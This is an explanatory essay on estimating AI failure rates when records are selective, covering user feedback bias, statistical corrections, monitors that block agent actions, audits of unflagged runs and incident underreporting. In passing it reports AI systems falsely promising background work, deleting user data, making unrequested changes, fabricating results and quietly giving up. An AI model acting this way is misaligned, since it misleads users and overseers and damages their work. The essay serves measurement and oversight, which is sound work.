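Skilled and unskilled users get different failure rates from the same model. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied about 27,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing them. They set aside some 6,000 that came from two sources, a viral prompt about making images and what was probably a bot in a gaming chat group. They used AI models to label the rest for the user's skill and signs of failure.

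Something went wrong in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations, but in only 24% of the least skilled users'. Skilled users brought harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. They also objected more, and 59% of the failures in their conversations were clearly visible from what they wrote, compared with 12% for the least skilled. Part of this last gap is built into the labels, because the labelling model counted questioning an answer as a sign of skill.

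In a constructed example using these rates, half of a company's users are highly skilled and half are in the least skilled group. Failures occur in 44% of conversations, and clearly visible failures in about 20%. As the product becomes popular, the share of skilled users falls to a tenth. The failure rate drops to 28% and the visible failure rate to about 6%, although the model has not changed. An assessor can detect this by calculating the failure rate separately for each group of users, such as those who joined in the same month. If the rate stays flat within every group while the overall rate falls, the mix of users has changed, and the system is probably the same.

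The purpose of a platform also affects who uses it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares WildChat with chats from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors rank the answers of two anonymous models. People go there to test models, so their conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. A failure rate from one platform is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on the other.

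### Which tasks they give it

Users tend to hand over the tasks they expect to go well, which lowers the measured failure rate. Suppose a coding agent would fail 5% of a team's 600 routine tasks and 40% of its 400 hard ones, or 19% of all 1,000. If the team gives the agent 540 of the routine tasks but only 40 of the hard ones, the log will show 43 failures in 580 tasks, or 7.4%.

Suppose the company then releases a new model that fails half as often on both kinds of task. The team comes to trust it and gives it 200 hard tasks instead of 40. The failure rate in the log is now 7.2%, so the record shows almost none of the improvement. A list of all the team's tasks, including those people did by hand, would show that the model was now getting more of the hard ones.

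Randomising doesn't remove selection bias if participants choose what to enter into the study. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found this when it repeated an experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

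The second study began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and covered more than 800 tasks. This time, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when random assignment ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

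Among returning developers, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most. METR believes AI speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

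*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside re-analysis, tested how much selection could affect the estimated speedup. It estimated a 20% speedup under assumptions chosen to favour large gains, compared with about 6% overall. Its author does not present the 20% as a best guess.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and experiments in which it sets the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then hold back fewer tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

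### Whether the company may keep the data

Some users do not let a company keep or study their conversations, and it is hard to say in advance whether their absence raises or lowers the measured failure rate. A lawyer who opts out because her work is confidential may ask harder questions than most people, in which case losing her conversations makes the system look better, while losing those of someone who mostly asks for recipes makes it look worse. WildChat has an obvious gap of this kind, since few people would paste a client's contract into a chat they had agreed to make public.

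If its privacy terms allow, a company can compare users who opted out with those who didn't, without reading anyone's messages, by measuring how often each group retries a request, abandons a session or cancels a subscription. A large difference would suggest that the stored conversations are unrepresentative, but similar figures would not prove that the system fails equally often for both groups.

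### Who rates and who complains

Ratings make a system look worse than it is if annoyed users rate more often, as Morandi and Viswanathan assume. But users may also approve of an answer that harms them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. In the feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this. Counting thumbs-down ratings would therefore understate this kind of failure, and training on approval might reinforce it.

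The share of such conversations in the feedback data also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute this to any particular model, because a change in who gave feedback could produce the same trend.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest comparing the share of conversations that receive a rating in each topic, which can be done without knowing which answers were good. Large differences between topics are direct evidence of selection. In the production system they cite, selection differed by more than 28 to 1 between types of interaction. Similar shares across topics would not rule out selection, however, because unhappy users might still rate more often within every topic.

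Users don't complain about most failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 WildChat conversations, and the model found failures in 62,557. The user clearly signalled a problem in 12% of these and gave no overt sign of one in 79%, while the other 9% were mixed. Counting only the failures that users clearly signalled would give a failure rate of 7.6% instead of 63%.

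The 79% is partly due to short chats. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so couldn't object in a later one. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The researchers also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old one-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were invisible. But no users reacted to the new answers because none were present, so this is weak evidence that people still overlook most failures.

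How often users object also depends on the subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a user can run the code and see it fail. In creative writing, the model more often missed what the user wanted without either the user or the model mentioning it. An assessor who ranked the two uses by complaints could easily get the order wrong. Assessors can correct for this by having someone check a random sample of the conversations that drew no complaint.

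### Who leaves

The most common invisible failure in that study was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly stops. A transcript alone often can't show whether the person gave up or had what they needed. If they gave up and never came back, the record omits any failures they would have had later.

In a constructed example, 1,000 people each give a system one task a week. The system fails on 5% of tasks for half of them and 30% for the other half, whose work suits it less well. Half of all failures cause the user to quit. In the first week, the failure rate is 17.5%. Ten weeks later, about 388 people remain from the first group and 98 from the second, and the failure rate has fallen to 10%. A chart of the weekly failure rate would show steady improvement even though the system had not improved.

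If failures were driving users away, the number of users would shrink, unless new customers had replaced those who left. A more reliable sign would be an unusually high failure rate in the last recorded sessions of people who never returned.

### Comparing volunteered feedback with wider traffic

Feedback from unhappy users can still show an assessor what to look for in the rest of the traffic. At Meta, engineers can click "Like" or "Dislike" on a session with a coding agent. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of disliked sessions to learn what had gone wrong, and found three main kinds of failure. The agent departed from its instructions (by ignoring them or making changes nobody had asked for), got stuck in loops, or repeatedly misused its tools (for example, by calling one that did not exist).

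They then built an AI classifier for each kind of failure and ran the classifiers on 10% of daily traffic, about 8,000 sessions, to see how common these failures were outside the disliked set. Their published rate, 29.2% of sessions with at least one flagged failure, comes from a separate random sample of about 42,900 sessions over five weeks. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16% of sessions, misused tools in 14%, made unrequested changes in 7% and got stuck in loops in 5%. Some sessions had more than one kind of failure.

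The random sample shows that these failures were common across the company's traffic, which the disliked sessions alone could not have shown. But the failure categories came from the disliked sessions, so no classifier was designed to catch problems that engineers missed, such as a subtle security hole in code they were pleased with. The researchers required at least 80% precision, so up to about a fifth of the flags for any one category could be false alarms. They set no similar requirement for recall. They also do not report how many sessions received a dislike, so readers cannot calculate how far a count of dislikes would have understated the problem.

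OpenAI has tried using worsening user mood as a form of unintentional feedback. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to check whether the model had done anything to cause it. The conversations came only from users whose settings allowed this use. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

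In one case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted hours later that it could not do the work. In another, it answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the user lost their data. The judges also found problems that the users appeared not to notice. In one conversation, the model polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges came across this conversation only because the messages expressed distress.

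If violations are twice as common in conversations where mood worsens as they are elsewhere, reading those conversations is a useful way to find violations but a poor way to count them. Suppose, for illustration, that mood worsens in 10% of conversations. Those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations, and an assessor who read nothing else would miss the other 82%.

AI judges can read far more conversations than people can, but *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about replacing user ratings with them entirely. Language models resolved between 9% and 32% more cases when they could use the user's feedback, yet an AI judge often preferred the answers written without it. The judge tended to make mistakes on the same cases that the model could not fix on its own. The paper speculates that users have information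 about their own problems that neither the judge nor the model has.

### Why a million conversations can be worth 400

A larger log does not remove these biases, and the statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how little its size helps. For every conversation, score 1 if it entered the record and 0 if it didn't, and separately score 1 if it failed and 0 if it didn't. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores over all conversations, f the share that the company recorded, and σ the standard deviation of the failure score. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that

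recorded rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The formula holds regardless of why conversations entered the record, as long as the record correctly shows which ones failed. The gap between the two rates equals the covariance of the two scores divided by f. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, σ and √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the formula.

In a constructed example, a company records 1% of its 100 million conversations. The true failure rate is 1%, so σ is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.0995, or about half a percentage point, and the log shows a failure rate of 1.5%. In this example, even a correlation of 0.005 means that failed conversations were about one and a half times as likely as successful ones to enter the log.

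To see what such a log is worth, one can ask how large a random sample would have the same average squared error. For a random sample of m conversations from a large population, that error is about σ²/m. For the log it is ρ² × (1 − f)/f × σ². Setting the two equal makes σ² cancel, and leaves the approximation that *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives in compact form:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

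With these numbers, the million recorded conversations estimate the failure rate about as accurately as 400 random ones would. If failed conversations were nine and a half times as likely as successful ones to enter the log, the ratio implied by Morandi and Viswanathan's production figures, the log would show a failure rate of 8.8% and estimate the true rate less accurately than two random conversations. Engineers looking for failures to fix would still do better with the log, which in the first case contains about 15,000, while a random sample of 400 would contain perhaps four.

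Meng's example was the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey, he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump, meaning Trump's supporters were slightly under-represented. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would predict his vote share no better than a random sample of about 400.

Random sampling works because it keeps ρ extremely small. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates Meng's result that the size of ρ under random sampling is typically about 1/√N, where N is the population size. For a population of 100 million conversations, that is 0.0001, a fiftieth of the correlation in the example.

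The usual 95% confidence interval for the company's log would run from about 1.47% to 1.52%, but the true value is about 41 standard errors from the log's estimate. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies Meng's framework to a poll for the 2024 US election, shows that this distance in standard errors grows with the square root of the number of responses if ρ and f stay the same. With four times as many conversations, the log would still show 1.5%, but the true value would be about 82 standard errors away.

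One can't calculate ρ from the log alone, because every conversation in it has a recording score of 1. The true rate must come from another source. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes how researchers did this for surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, using official US figures on vaccine uptake as the true rate.

### What an assessor can check

An assessor can start by comparing the users in the record with all users, using whatever data the company has on both, such as how long they have had an account, whether they pay, how often they use the system and what they use it for. If paying customers make up 40% of users but 70% of those who leave ratings, the average rating mostly describes paying customers. Reweighting the ratings can correct that imbalance, but it can't correct the bias that arises when the users who leave ratings differ from the others in their own group.

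Tracking people who stopped using the system takes more work. The assessor can take everyone who joined in a given month, keep all of them in the calculation whether or not they stayed, and read the last sessions of a random sample of those who stopped. Contacting some of them would help distinguish people who gave up on the system from those who had finished a project.

The most informative check is to choose conversations at random and ask those users for a rating, instead of waiting for volunteers. The result is much more precise when most of them reply. If a company asks about 1,000 conversations and gets 600 replies, 60 of them from dissatisfied users, the dissatisfied share is 10% of the replies but could be anywhere from 6% to 46% of the 1,000, depending on the 400 people who did not answer. If reminders raised the total to 950 replies, 95 of them from dissatisfied users, the range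 would narrow to between 9.5% and 14.5%. The company would learn more about its overall rate of dissatisfaction from those 350 extra replies than from another million volunteered ratings. Someone other than the user should also check some of the same conversations, since a satisfied user may not have noticed that the answer was wrong.

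## Estimating what monitors block, miss and remove

A monitor may intervene before an agent's actions take effect. Suppose a coding agent issues a command to delete a folder that the user never asked it to touch. This counts as an attempt whether or not the command runs. The monitor scores the command and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The system may then block the flagged command, or let it run and queue it for review. If the command runs, it may destroy a week's work or remove an empty folder. A reviewer later confirms or dismisses the flag, and the company keeps or discards the record of the run.

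In a constructed example, an agent does 1,000,000 runs and attempts one such deletion in 2,000 of them. The monitor flags 1,200 of those 2,000 runs, along with 800 harmless ones. It blocks 1,000 of the 1,200 real attempts it flags and lets the other 200 run while they wait for review. Most of the deleted files turn out to be worthless or backed up.

| What someone could count | Number |
|---|---|
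| Runs with an attempted deletion | 2,000 |
| Flagged runs | 2,000 |
| Flags that reviewers confirm | 1,200 |
| Deletions that go ahead | 1,000 |
| Users who lose data | 100 |

The number of flags matches the number of attempts only by coincidence, because the monitor raised 800 false alarms and missed 800 attempts.

All the other counts can change while the number of attempts stays the same. If the company started blocking every flagged command, only 800 deletions would go ahead, and about 80 users would lose data instead of 100. Better backups would reduce that number further, and a lower threshold would produce more flags. Only the number of attempts is direct evidence of what the model tends to do. The best measure is the number of runs with at least one attempt, because a blocked agent may try again, and counting the repeated attempts would make a strict monitor appear to cause bad behaviour.

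### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

When a monitor blocks a deletion, nobody learns whether the deletion would have done damage. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which people see an outcome (a "label" in machine learning) only if an earlier decision let the case proceed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as a core problem in evaluating AI for decisions that people now make, because the available data come from the decision process the AI is supposed to improve.

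*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a well-known study of the problem, examines bail decisions in New York City. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers obtained records of 758,027 defendants arrested by the city's police between 2008 and 2013. They analysed 554,689 of these cases and kept the rest for a final check. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, of whom 15.2% failed to appear. Nobody can know how many of the others would have failed to appear if released.

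The researchers trained an algorithm to predict whether a defendant would miss court, based on age, current charge and criminal record. They wanted to know whether it would decide whom to jail better than the judges did. There is no outcome to check if the algorithm would release someone a judge had jailed, but the result is known if it would jail someone a judge had released, since a defendant in jail can't skip court.

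They used this asymmetry by comparing lenient and strict judges. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, and had the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matched the second group's. The second group had 9.9% fewer failures to appear than the most lenient group. The algorithm would have had 20.1% fewer by jailing the same number of people. All of its extra jailings would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, compared with only a third of the judges' extra jailings.

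*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls this method "contraction", and tests it on data from health care and insurance as well as criminal justice.

Contraction requires the lenient and strict judges to have similar mixes of cases. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working at the time. Kleinberg and colleagues compared cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and found no systematic relation between the defendants' recorded characteristics and the judge's leniency.

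The method also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using information missing from the data, such as a defendant's demeanour. If they were better, the people they released would be safer than the data suggested, and the judges' skill would make the algorithm look better than it is. To test this, the researchers trained a model only on people released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict outcomes for people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been better at using the missing information, the model would have underestimated the risk, but its predictions were about right.

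Contraction cannot evaluate a policy that releases people whom the judges jailed. To evaluate such a policy, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On this assumption, the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people. But a judge might have jailed someone because of a gang tattoo that was not in the data, in which case released defendants with similar records would be a poor guide to how that person would have behaved. The researchers also tried the harshest assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have failed to appear. The estimated reduction was then 58% of the original estimate.

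Medicine has a similar problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers patients whose chance of recovery nobody can observe because of earlier treatment decisions. Statisticians can weight the observed cases or fill in the missing outcomes, but neither method reveals those patients' true chance of recovery. Both methods require assumptions that are hard to defend when doctors' forecasts determine whose recovery is observed, especially if those forecasts depend on unrecorded bedside details.

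A company could apply the lenient-and-strict comparison to its monitor by assigning runs at random to one of two thresholds. In a hypothetical example, each threshold gets 100,000 runs. The lenient one blocks 1,000 runs and lets through 300 harmful ones, while the strict one blocks 3,000 and lets through 200 harmful ones. The extra 2,000 blocks prevented about 100 harmful runs, so about 95% of them prevented no harm. The comparison assumes that the agent behaves the same way under both thresholds, and it gives no information about the runs that both would block. A company should use this comparison only where it can tolerate the worst result of letting an action through.

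*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes such comparisons. It treats the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, a variable that affects whether an outcome becomes visible but has no other connection with that outcome. Randomly assigning thresholds helps satisfy this condition, but the agent must also be unaffected by which threshold it gets.

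Blocking a command leaves more evidence than jailing a defendant before trial. The blocked command proves that the agent attempted it, if the company keeps the record, whereas nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Selective labels are therefore mainly a problem for estimating harms. They can also affect counts of attempts if a block ends the run, because nobody sees what the agent would have tried later.

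### Auditing unflagged runs

In the deletion example, the company wouldn't know that there had been 2,000 attempts. It would know only that the monitor flagged 2,000 runs and that reviewers confirmed 1,200. To estimate how many it missed, the company can take an audit sample, which here means choosing 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged runs at random and having people read them closely. Suppose they find 4 failures. Then

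missed failures ≈ 998,000 × 4 / 5,000 ≈ 800

recall ≈ 1,200 / (1,200 + 800) = 60%

The agent's estimated failure rate is 0.2%, compared with the 0.12% that confirmed flags alone would suggest.

This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 4 failures. The 95% interval for the average number of failures in such a sample runs from 1.09 to 10.24. With an average of 1.09, 4 or more failures would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and with an average of 10.24, 4 or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Scaling up the interval gives roughly 220 to 2,040 missed failures, so recall could be anywhere from 37% to 85%.

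If a share q of the unflagged runs were failures, the chance of finding none in an audit of 5,000 would be (1 − q)^5,000. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3 in 5,000, so the monitor could have missed up to about 600 failures even if the audit found none.

Reading the most suspicious unflagged runs finds more failures, but it leaves the company less certain about the rest. Suppose 48,000 of the unflagged runs scored just below the threshold. The company audits 2,500 of those and 2,500 of the other 950,000, and finds 30 failures in the first group and none in the second. That implies about 576 missed failures near the threshold. But because the company checked only 2,500 of the 950,000 lower-scoring runs, that group could still contain up to about 1,140 failures. The company must also estimate failures separately for each group, because the audit deliberately over-represented the suspicious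 runs. Treating both groups as a single random sample would give an estimate of almost 6,000 missed failures.

Auditors' mistakes matter more when failures are this rare. If auditors called one sound run in 1,000 a failure, a sample of 5,000 would produce about 5 false failures, more than the 4 found in the original audit. A second person should check each apparent failure. Overlooked failures are harder to correct. If auditors notice only 80% of the failures they read, the sample probably contains about 5, and the monitor missed about 1,000 overall. The company must also draw the sample before it deletes its unflagged logs.

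### When the monitor changes but the agent does not

Suppose the company's previous monitor had a recall of 30%, compared with 60% for the new one. If the agent made 2,000 attempts per million runs in both periods, reviewers would have confirmed 600 failures per million runs with the old monitor and 1,200 with the new one. The rate of attempts would be unchanged, but the agent would look twice as dangerous on a chart of confirmed failures. Dividing each count by that monitor's recall gives 2,000 for both periods. The company could also run the new monitor on stored runs from the earlier period. If it finds failures at the same rate as in the later period, the apparent increase came from the change of monitor.

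A recall figure measured before a company replaces its model may also be useless afterwards, even if the monitor hasn't changed. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested monitors that learn what an agent's healthy runs look like and raise an alarm when a run departs from that pattern. One monitor had learned from runs of Qwen 2.5. When Dubey used it on Llama 3.1, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and a failed run had only a 53% chance of scoring as more suspicious than a healthy one, about the same as guessing. Recalibrating the monitor on healthy Llama runs increased the 53% to 88.5%.

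### Planted and natural failures

Measuring recall by audit takes a lot of work when an audit of 5,000 runs finds only 4 failures. Planting failures and counting how many the monitor catches takes much less. But if the monitor catches 180 of 200 planted failures and only 60% of natural ones, the company will divide its 1,200 confirmed failures by 0.9 and estimate 1,333 attempts instead of 2,000.

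One reason for such a gap is that testers may plant a different mix of failures from the one that occurs naturally. In a constructed example, a monitor catches 95% of runs in which the agent gets stuck in a loop and 20% of those in which it makes up a result. If 80% of the planted failures are loops and the rest are made-up results, measured recall is 80%. If only 30% of natural failures are loops and the rest are made-up results, recall on natural failures is 42.5%. Reweighting by type can correct this if the company knows the natural mix, but planted failures may also be easier to spot than natural ones of the same type.

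Dubey's study provides a little evidence on this. The planted failures included loops, repeated tool errors, departures from the goal and corrupted content. On runs by real agents, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the planted loops, depending on the dataset. Dubey also collected 30 runs with nothing planted, 11 of which failed. In seven the agent silently gave up, in three it made up a count, and in one it gave an answer that its sources did not properly support. The monitors caught only one of the three made-up counts and could not detect the seven silent failures, although a simple check for an unfinished answer caught all seven.

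With only three made-up counts, the monitors' true recall on that type could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The agents also ran at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Even monitors calibrated at that temperature raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, so the setting may explain some of the poor performance. A follow-up study of 55 runs produced two made-up results, fewer than the ten its plan required, and Dubey makes no claim about detection from it. The study gives better evidence that natural failures can differ in kind from planted ones. According to Dubey, testers can insert a tool error into a live run but not a fabrication.

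Testing a monitor on known failures, such as those OpenAI's employees reported, has a similar problem, because obvious failures are more likely to become known. Developers may also design a check around the failures they have seen. Dubey wrote a set of checks after inspecting a batch of failures, and one of them, on the agent's totals, caught 60% of that batch but 54% of a later one. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but testing on a new batch was the right precaution.

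Assumed recall can be much further from the measured value. Dubey simulated a system that sends doubtful cases to an AI judge, at first assuming that the judge would catch 90% of failures. In a test on 161 prompts, a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% (confidence interval 44% to 65%). When the simulation used the measured figures, the system's detection rate fell from 82% to 43% of the rate the simulation achieved by judging every step.

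### Using two imperfect inspectors

Sometimes nobody can be certain whether a run contains a failure. Even a careful reviewer will miss some subtle errors in a long coding session. If one reviewer finds an average of 4 errors per run, the true average could be 4 with perfect recall or 10 with 40% recall. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain that the true rate is not identifiable from one inspector's counts if the inspector's recall is unknown.

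A second, independent inspector makes an estimate possible. If the records show which defects each one found, the share of B's finds that A also found estimates A's recall. Dividing A's total by that recall gives

estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

The same method, known as capture–recapture, can estimate unreported incidents from overlapping incident lists.

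The capture-recapture formula assumes that two inspectors find defects independently. This assumption often fails, because defects that are easy for one inspector tend to be easy for the other. In Dubey's data, two detectors examined 1,002 planted failures. One caught 645 and the other caught 429, including 372 that both caught, and 300 were missed by both. The formula estimates the total as 645 × 429 / 372, or about 744 failures, which is 26% too low. It also puts the better detector's recall at 87%, when the true figure is 64%.

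The two detectors used the same stream of data about each run, so it is unsurprising that they shared blind spots. Pairing one with an AI judge would not guarantee independence. In Dubey's tests, the judge caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted content, while the monitor caught all the corrupted-content cases. If detectors specialise in different failures, they catch too few of the same cases and the formula overestimates the total. Estimating each type of failure separately reduces this error but may leave too few cases of each type.

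Gadrich and Katriel show that an estimate is possible even if the inspectors report only how many defects they found in each item, without saying which ones. It uses the covariance of their counts, which measures how far the counts rise and fall together:

average defects per item = (A's average count × B's average count) / covariance

Each inspector's average count is the true average times that inspector's recall. If the number of defects per item follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for events that occur independently at a steady rate), the covariance of the two counts is the true average times both recalls, because only defects that both inspectors catch make their counts vary together. Dividing the product of the average counts by the covariance therefore gives the true average, and dividing the covariance by B's average count gives A's recall.

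In one simulation, each item had 10 defects on average, and one inspector caught 40% of them while the other caught 70%. The expected counts are 4 and 7, and the covariance between the inspectors' counts is 2.8, so the formula gives 4 × 7 / 2.8 = 10. The estimates averaged 10.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5 for 100 items, and 10.1 with a standard deviation of 1.0 for 500 items.

The Poisson assumption is doubtful for AI agents, since a hard task may produce many errors and an easy one none. The covariance is the product of the two recalls and the variance of the true number of defects, and in a Poisson distribution that variance equals the average. If the variance were twice the average, the covariance would double to 5.6, and the formula would give 5 defects per run instead of 10, with recalls of 80% and 140%. The assessor could at least tell from the impossible 140% that something was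 wrong. With inspectors who caught 30% and 40%, the same mistake would produce recalls of 60% and 80%, which would not look suspicious.

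## Estimating how many incidents go unreported

A company can audit the runs that its monitor did not flag, but outsiders have to work from the incidents that become public. The best-known collections of these incidents rely mostly on news coverage. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and its editors sort them into incidents. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses language models to pick out AI incidents from clusters of news stories. Neither collection shows how many incidents never reached it.

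### From a harm to a database entry

A harm has to pass six filters to reach an incident database, and each filter removes different kinds of harm. The first, detection, removes harms that are slow and spread across many people. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees a single rejection, and someone would have to compare thousands of them to find the pattern.

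Some harms are never reported as AI incidents because the victims don't know that AI was involved. Someone fooled by a cloned voice, for example, may report only a phone scam. In 2025 the FBI's internet crime centre received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI. The share that involved AI is probably higher, because 85% of the complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media.

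Even a harm that people recognise can go uncounted if nobody records it. The lender in the example might replace its model before anyone names the problem.

Next, whoever holds the record has to disclose it. Companies have an obvious reason not to, governments hold back some cases linked to terrorism, and most victims don't come forward. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private American consumer organisation). At that rate, there would be about 21 victims for every complaint. But the surveys are old and not specific to AI-assisted fraud. If 10% of victims of AI-assisted fraud complained, there would be only ten victims for every complaint.

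A public record can also depend heavily on one company's openness. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, and 21 of them come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Thirteen involve Claude Mythos Preview and one involves Claude Opus 4.6. These counts are poor evidence that Mythos Preview misbehaved more often, because they also depend on how many incidents each system card described in enough detail.

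Someone then has to add the report to a database. At the time of the framework paper, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, mostly by sending in articles they happened to read. An incident is therefore more likely to be included if it appears in the publications those people follow.

The last filter is the database's definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD lists events that could have led to harm as hazards, separately from incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) excludes deepfakes from its catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents. A deepfake scam could therefore count as an incident in one collection and be absent from another.

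Databases can count too many incidents as well as too few. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database held 1,460, but part of that difference comes from duplicates. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it may count a follow-up story months later as a new incident. The framework's researchers searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

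### What companies tell investors

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured disclosure to one audience, investors in American companies. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and could link 307 to 21 companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and event-driven filings from the following 12 months.

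Of the 307 incidents, four were identifiable in the filings and another three appeared only through a legal consequence such as a lawsuit, for a total of seven, or 2.3%. For 278 of the others, the filings contained general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, but the warnings matched both in only 84 cases.

To check for disclosures that the search had missed, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the remaining 300 incidents, and found none. But the sample included only 20 of the 278 incidents with general warnings. The other 20 came from the 22 incidents for which the search had found no related language. Finding nothing in 20 cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%, which would add 39 disclosures among the 278. Even then, about 85% of the incidents would be missing from the filings.

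Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a low disclosure rate does not mean that they broke the law. The incidents they disclosed tended to have large costs or legal consequences, such as the losses of about $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car unit. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and few single incidents matter much to the finances of companies that size.

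The study also can't show how many incidents never became public, because it started with ones that were already in a database. Estimating that would mean starting with a company's internal records and checking which incidents appear in the database.

*Whose Risks Count?* checks only whether companies' filings mentioned the relevant type of risk at all, which is an easier test for companies to pass. It merged three databases into 9,001 incidents, of which 1,901 involved a company with filings both before and after the event. Using 24 risk types, it found that in half of these incidents the company did not mention the relevant type in either set of filings. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

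The companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, which is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's figure. Both studies draw on the AI Incident Database, so their results are not independent. But their samples and methods differ, which makes it less likely that the low rate is due to the way one study searched for incidents.

Matching incidents to listed companies also changed the mix of harms. Misuse by malicious actors made up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of those the researchers could match, partly because many misuse records did not name a company that had supplied or used the AI. So neither study provides much evidence about how fraud or other deliberate misuse gets reported.

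### Why a rising count gives no failure rate

The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. Three things could have produced it:

reported incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

A 55% rise in reported harms could occur whether harms per use fell, rose or stayed the same. If the share of harms reported stayed constant, harms per use fell by 48% if use tripled, but rose by about 30% if use grew by only 20%. If journalists and volunteers became 55% more likely to report a given harm, use and harms per use may not have changed. Estimating a failure rate from the totals therefore requires a measure of use and some estimate of how reporting changed.

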